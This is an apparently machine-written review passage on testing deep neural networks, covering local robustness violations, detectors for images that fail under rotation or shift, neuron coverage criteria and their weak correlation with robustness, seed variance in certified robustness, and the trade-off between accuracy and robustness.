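Test generation can expose the same weakness repeatedly as easily as test selection can. Downing and Bultan ran their sampling tool, MuL2, for two hours on a network that recognises 58 types of Chinese street sign with 98.08% accuracy. It found 390 altered images of a warning sign with an exclamation mark that the network classified as a crosswalk sign, so all 390 violations of local robustness involve the same pair of classes.

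MuL2 samples around many correctly classified images in one run, which helps find different pairs. It also checks that each sample is a possible image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. On ImageNet, it found 1,310 violations in 132 pairs for one network and 909 violations in 194 pairs for another. The second network had fewer but more varied violations. The researchers used different radii for the two networks, so these figures don't show which is more robust.

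The researchers also measured how many violations MuL2 discards because they lie in the ball of a differently labelled image too. For this, they used larger radii than in their first experiments on the same networks, such as 11 instead of 4 for the MNIST networks:

| Network | Violations found | Discarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 15,573 | 279 | 1.8% |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 12,098 | 342 | 2.8% |
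| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 5,158 | 184 | 3.6% |

The CIFAR-10 radius was 3,500 in L2 distance. Spread evenly over the image, that changes every colour value by about 63 out of 255 levels, far more than verifiers usually allow. Even so, the check discarded few violations. Some of the rest may still be close to where the label should change, because the check compares each violation only with the images in the test run. A person might see a different object in an altered image that isn't close to any of them.

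The tool discarded violations after running the network on them. Checking for overlaps beforehand took so much time that the tool ended up with fewer valid violations, for example 6,826 instead of 11,756 on LeNet5.

### Which images fail when they rotate or shift?

Cameras often tilt, but they rarely change every pixel in the worst possible way. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) tried to identify images that a network misclassifies after a small rotation or shift. They used three networks on each of the datasets CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

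For each image, they created random copies, rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They defined the image's neighbour accuracy as the share of these copies, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. An image was "weak" if its neighbour accuracy was below 75% or, in a stricter version, 50%. On CIFAR-10, 42% of test images were weak at the 75% cut-off and 20% at the 50% cut-off.

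Their simplest detector needs no labels once the tester has set a threshold. It runs the network on 15 altered copies of an image and computes Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the share of copies that receive label i. If the network labels nine copies as birds, four as cats and two as dogs, the sum is 0.45. If all 15 receive the same label, it is 1. The detector marks the image as weak when the sum is low. One minus this sum is the DeepGini formula, applied to the predicted labels of several copies instead of the softmax probabilities of one image.

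They also trained a small classifier to recognise weak images from the network's activations, so it needs no altered copies of an image at test time. The next table compares both detectors with detection by low softmax confidence, on one CIFAR-10 network at the 75% cut-off. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Detector | Images flagged | Flagged images that are weak | Weak images caught |
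|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 1,424 | 86% | 24% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,608 | 83% | 75% |
| 15 altered copies | 4,971 | 95% | 93% |

Low confidence is a fairly reliable sign of weakness, but Zhong and colleagues found many images that the network classified correctly and confidently until they were rotated or shifted. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the confidence cut-off and the other methods, because the cut-off flagged far fewer images. A looser cut-off would have caught more weak images but would also have raised more false alarms.

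The success of the 15 copies isn't surprising either, since they undergo the same kinds of change that define weakness. Like the robustness radius, the detector can't reveal stable errors. If the network reads a barred 7 as a 2 and does the same for every altered copy, the neighbour accuracy is zero, but the predictions agree perfectly and the detector misses the error.

Weak images also tended to be closer to other classes in the network's internal activations. Zhong and colleagues divided each image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other class centre. On one CIFAR-10 network, this ratio averaged 0.96 for images below the 50% cut-off and 0.58 for the rest. They interpret a higher ratio as closeness to the decision boundary, but the ratio, like DSA, measures distances between activations.

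The activation classifier also worked on networks that steer a simulated car, though less accurately. It had to identify road images where adding rain or fog would change the steering angle too much. Its best F1 score, which combines the table's two percentages into one number, was 78.9%. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score averaged about 73% across the three networks at the 75% cut-off.

### Does a small radius predict realistic failures?

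The network may still correctly classify a rotated image even if the original has a small robustness radius. Moving a digit by a single pixel can turn black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, which is an L-infinity change of nearly 1. The shifted copy is then outside a ball of radius 0.05 around the original, so a proof for that ball doesn't cover it.

The radius also depends on the most damaging direction, while a rotation moves the image in a direction that has nothing to do with the network's weaknesses. These invented images show how the two can disagree, assuming that the margin falls steadily:

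| Image | Margin | Gradient norm | Estimated radius | Margin lost per degree | Label changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100° |
| K | 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 20° |

H has the smaller radius, but only K fails within a 30° rotation. There is still some reason to expect a link between radius and failure under rotation, because if two images lose margin at similar rates, the one with the smaller margin will fail first under both kinds of change.

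Recent work provides only indirect evidence. In 2025, Yan and Weng's radius-based method did well on corrupted images, but they measured each image's radius after corrupting it. This approach helps a tester whose pool already contains blurred photographs. It doesn't show whether a sharp photograph's radius predicts the network's failure on a blurred copy.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examines combinations of realistic changes, such as blur, contrast and scale. Three changes with six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the tests that involve one or two changes and trains a model to predict the results for three or four. On four image tasks and one language task, it estimated overall robustness with an error below 7% and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network.

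These scores describe a whole test set, so they don't identify the fragile images. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images after blurring and on 80% after a change of contrast. If failures under the two changes are independent, and combining the changes causes no new failures, it is right on 72% after both. If every image that fails under blur also fails under the contrast change, it is right on 80%. The second case would suggest that some images are generally fragile, as they would have to be for a tester to predict one kind of fragility from another. Arif and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence between changes, but it doesn't use robustness radii.

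To test this directly, researchers would measure the radius of each image that a network classifies correctly, then rotate or blur the image and record whether the prediction becomes wrong. If 30% of the most fragile tenth failed, compared with 5% of the most robust tenth, the radius would be a useful warning. As with misclassifications, researchers would also have to compare images with similar softmax probabilities to see whether the radius adds any information beyond those probabilities.

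## Do accuracy, coverage and robustness rank networks the same way?

Accuracy, coverage and robustness often rank networks differently. Networks with almost identical accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their predictions a verifier can prove robust. In the largest comparison described below, networks with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. A tester choosing between two networks therefore can't substitute one of these measures for another.

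### Ranking inputs and ranking networks

A score can separate correct from incorrect predictions within each network and still rank the networks incorrectly by number of errors. Suppose two networks classify the same 10,000 images, and within each network all correctly classified images have one radius and all misclassified images have another.

| Network | Accuracy | Radius, right | Radius, wrong | AUROC | Mean radius |
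|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Q | 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.093 |

Within each network, sorting images by radius, smallest first, puts every error ahead of every correctly classified image. But Q makes five times as many errors as P, even though its mean radius is almost five times as large. No single threshold works for both networks, because any threshold that catches Q's errors also flags every image that P classifies correctly.

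The scale of the robustness radii doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect comparisons between networks, and training can change the scale without making more predictions correct.

Two of Liu and colleagues' MNIST networks show the same pattern. On correctly classified images, the less accurate network had a mean certified radius more than twice that of the more accurate one. The more accurate network is deeper, though, so looser bounds may explain part of the gap.

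### What neuron coverage measures

Neuron coverage imitates code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. For a test set T and a threshold t, it is

NC = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons).

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage falls from 67% at a threshold of 0 to 17% at 0.75.

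Later variants use the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. In the last column below, a neuron's training outputs lie between 0 and 10, and two test inputs produce outputs of 2.5 and 12.

| Criterion | What it counts | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | Neurons with an output above the threshold | Covered, if t = 5 |
| k-multisection coverage (KMNC) | Sections reached, after dividing each training range into k equal parts | 1 of 10, if k = 10 |
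| Boundary coverage (NBC) | Regions reached above and below the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage (SNAC) | Neurons with an output above the training range | Covered |
| Top-k coverage (TKNC) | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for some input | Depends on the rest of the layer |

Surprise coverage divides the range of possible surprise adequacy scores into intervals and counts how many contain a test input's score. Guo and colleagues list further criteria published as recently as 2025.

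None of these criteria uses a label or a distance to the decision boundary, so they need not rank networks in the same order as accuracy or robustness. Suppose a test set covers 80 of a network's 100 neurons. Adding 100 neurons whose output is always zero would lower coverage from 80% to 40% without changing any prediction or radius.

The hope was that developers could use coverage to make a network more robust indirectly, by finding test inputs that raise coverage and retraining the network on them.

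### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness in 100 image classifiers, 56 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10. They trained 25 networks from four architecture families and attacked each one with three methods. They then retrained each network separately on the examples from each attack, producing the other 75.

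They calculated 25 metrics, including eight for coverage and two for robustness, and compared them using Kendall's correlation. The two robustness metrics were the CLEVER score and the global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network can magnify any change to any input.

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER (−0.16 to −0.29) on the original test images. At −0.29, the two measures rank just under 65% of network pairs in opposite orders. KMNC, TKNC and one surprise score also correlated negatively with CLEVER on CIFAR-10, where SNAC had a weak positive correlation. Most other pairs of coverage and robustness metrics showed no significant correlation.

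Networks whose coverage rose more when the researchers added adversarial examples to the test set didn't gain more robustness from retraining. The only significant correlation between the change in coverage and the change in robustness was negative, for TKNC on CIFAR-10.

The robustness metrics are the weak part of this study. CLEVER is only an estimate, and the global Lipschitz constant is the product of every layer's worst case, even if those worst cases can't occur together. With about 50 networks per dataset, the study could also have missed a weak correlation between coverage and the true radii. The study is good evidence that coverage can't replace these two metrics, but it doesn't test coverage against radii from a verifier.

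It also can't show how coverage relates to accuracy, since the researchers accepted only networks above a minimum accuracy, such as 98% on MNIST.

### Do test sets with higher coverage find more errors?

Researchers can also keep the network fixed and compare test sets. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up. If so, the adversarial search would explain why tools that raised coverage also found many errors. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, report that the 2019 paper found no correlation on natural inputs between a test set's coverage and its number of misclassified inputs.

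To raise coverage directly, Harel-Canada and colleagues extended two standard attacks with a term that rewards more even activity across neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. In 64 comparisons between coverage and the attacks' success rate, they found only two strong positive correlations and 33 negative ones. In 44 comparisons, higher coverage went with less natural-looking images.

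This result is partly due to the method, because an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to change the prediction and can be expected to succeed somewhat less often. The experiment shows that pursuing coverage can make errors harder to find, but not that natural test sets with high coverage contain fewer errors.

Retraining experiments gave similar results. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-guided tool. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports their findings that higher coverage didn't lead to higher quality and that the tool was less effective than PGD.

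Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a particularly direct comparison, using a network that finds people in crowded scenes. They retrained the network on altered images on which it had done much worse than on the originals. In one version of the experiment, each altered image also had to raise coverage. Retraining made the network more robust, but they found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

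### A newer criterion and its problems

Defenders of coverage replied that the early criteria measured the wrong thing. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that these criteria treat each neuron separately and reduce its output to a few states. Their criterion, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. It averages the absolute covariances between every pair of neurons in each layer, then adds up the averages for all layers.

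One experiment tested whether NLC is higher for more varied inputs. One test set had thousands of different film reviews, and two others had shuffled copies of just 100 reviews. NLC was 1,280 for the varied set and 133 and 11 for the shuffled sets. Most older criteria were higher for the larger shuffled set than for the varied set.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found several faults in NLC. The simplest appears with a single neuron. If two inputs produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set can have lower coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs:

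| Order of outputs | Value after the first two | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, then 5, −5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5, −5, then 10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

On ImageNet networks, shuffling the same test images changed NLC by up to 10.42%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the total depends little on the other layers.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on inputs near the decision boundary. They created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network and counted how many each set of test images exposed. Ordinary test images exposed 44. Copies of these images, changed by an attack that kept their predicted labels the same, exposed 46. The researchers say that such changes move images closer to the boundary and make them better at uncovering faults, but two extra faulty networks out of 101 is very weak evidence.

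In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage on transformer language models, the type of network behind today's chatbots, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are all several years old. They altered text in two ways, using harmless noise that left the model's prediction unchanged (such as "Htow" for "How") and adversarial changes that altered the prediction (such as "medicwne" for "medicine").

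If coverage responds to errors, adversarial text should raise it much more than noise does. For Llama 2-type models, adding noise raised SNAC by 0.218 and adding adversarial text raised it by 0.226. Across all criteria and model types, the two increases differed by an average of about 0.3 percentage points. The paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32 for this average, and the rounded values in its table give 0.23. Some of the differences are statistically significant, but almost all of the increase in coverage comes from the text being new rather than from the errors.

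Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It tracked input variety in 26 of 33 settings and class balance in 30. Coverage might therefore help a tester notice that a test set is repetitive, as the 100 shuffled reviews were. It gives little indication of which network is more robust or which test set contains more errors.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed controls the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. Comparing networks trained on the same task with different seeds is a good way to check whether similar accuracy implies similar robustness. Besides their ten MNIST networks, Le and Cao trained ten to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The table shows the share of 100 test images that the verifier proved robust.

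| Images | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, partly because training stopped at a set accuracy. Yet networks that a tester would consider equally accurate differed by as much as 83 points in the share of inputs proved robust.

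The radii may differ much less than these shares. On MNIST, the mean share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, so many images have certified radii in that narrow range. Suppose a typical network follows the mean figures, and another seed makes every radius one sixth larger. A radius of 0.006 becomes 0.007, so the share proved at 0.007 rises from 54.3% to 81.6%, but the order of the images by radius doesn't change. Reporting the whole distribution of radii would show this kind of shift better than a share at one ε.

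Le and Cao compare the spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on improving certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The highest standard deviation on each of Le and Cao's datasets is larger than all these gains, though on the Mars images it isn't statistically significantly larger than the 9.85-point gain.

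The published gains may still come from the proposed methods rather than luck. Le and Cao describe ordinary training with no step to enlarge the radii, while the 11 papers propose ways to improve certified robustness. Networks trained for that purpose may vary much less between seeds. But readers can't judge a gain from a single training run without an estimate of this variation.

Le and Cao also asked whether a seed that does well on some images does well on others. They split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results between the halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but on the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on ε.

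They conclude that choosing the best seed may not give a network that is more robust on new data. The evidence for this is limited, because with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars networks also differed by only about six points at that ε, and with 50 images in each half, chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

### What certified accuracy combines

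Certified accuracy counts an image only if the network is right and the verifier proves it robust, so a network can't score well by giving the same answer to everything. But one number can't show which of the two conditions failed. These two invented networks have the same certified accuracy on 100 images:

| Network | Right, proved | Right, not proved | Wrong, proved | Wrong, not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
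| V | 60 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| W | 60 | 2 | 30 | 8 |

V is right on 95 images and W on 62. The verifier proves robustness for 60 of V's predictions and 90 of W's. V ranks first on accuracy, so someone who expects no attacks would want it. W ranks first on the share of predictions proved robust, and the two tie on certified accuracy.

A better verifier could break the tie without any change to the networks. If it proved 20 more of V's correct predictions robust, V's certified accuracy would rise to 80%.

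Le and Cao report the share p of predictions that the verifier proves robust, rather than certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both correct and proved robust. For a network with accuracy a, certified accuracy is at least a + p − 100% and at most the smaller of a and p. The difference between p and certified accuracy is small for their MNIST networks, which make very few errors. The Mars networks have an accuracy of about 84%, and on average 62.1% of their predictions are proved robust at ε = 0.0006. If their accuracy is the same on the 100 images, certified accuracy could be anywhere from about 46% to 62%.

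Certified accuracy is therefore useful for comparing networks on labelled data, especially if the researchers also report ordinary accuracy.

### Must a robust network be less accurate?

Training for robustness often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers disagree about whether the data make this loss unavoidable or whether better training could prevent it.

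Dong and colleagues mention an argument that the conflict is fundamental, because robust networks learn different features from ordinary ones. An invented example shows how this could cost accuracy. Suppose a network has to tell two equally common classes apart using two sources of information:

- One strong feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 90% of the time.
- Each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

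The average of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.4 can move the average from 0.2 to −0.2, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a network that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. This network is more robust than one that uses the weak features, but 7.7 points less accurate when there is no attack.

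Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, which supports the view that accuracy and robustness are compatible. A classifier could give every input the label of the nearest training image. Any point within 0.1 of a training image is more than 0.1 from every training image with a different label, so this classifier would be correct at every training image and robust up to a distance of 0.1, about three times the usual ε.

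That proves a classifier can be accurate and robust on those particular images, but not that anyone can train one that does equally well on new images. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict even when samples from different classes are far apart. In the example with 100 weak features, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by far more than 0.8 in at least one feature, yet robustness to changes of 0.4 still lowers accuracy.

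In Le and Cao's more recent seed results, some MNIST networks were far more robust than others at the same accuracy, so accuracy doesn't determine robustness. But these results only cover distances below 0.01, and they don't show whether networks could also be robust at much larger distances without losing accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack is still far below accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network in 2024 classified about 74% of images correctly under attack, while Yan and Weng's 2025 WideResNet reached 97.6% on unaltered images. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because some of the attacks made the original object unrecognisable. A network that matched the best ordinary accuracy and was also robust on all the recognisable images would show that the rest of the gap comes from training, but the lack of such a network doesn't show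 that the rest is unavoidable.
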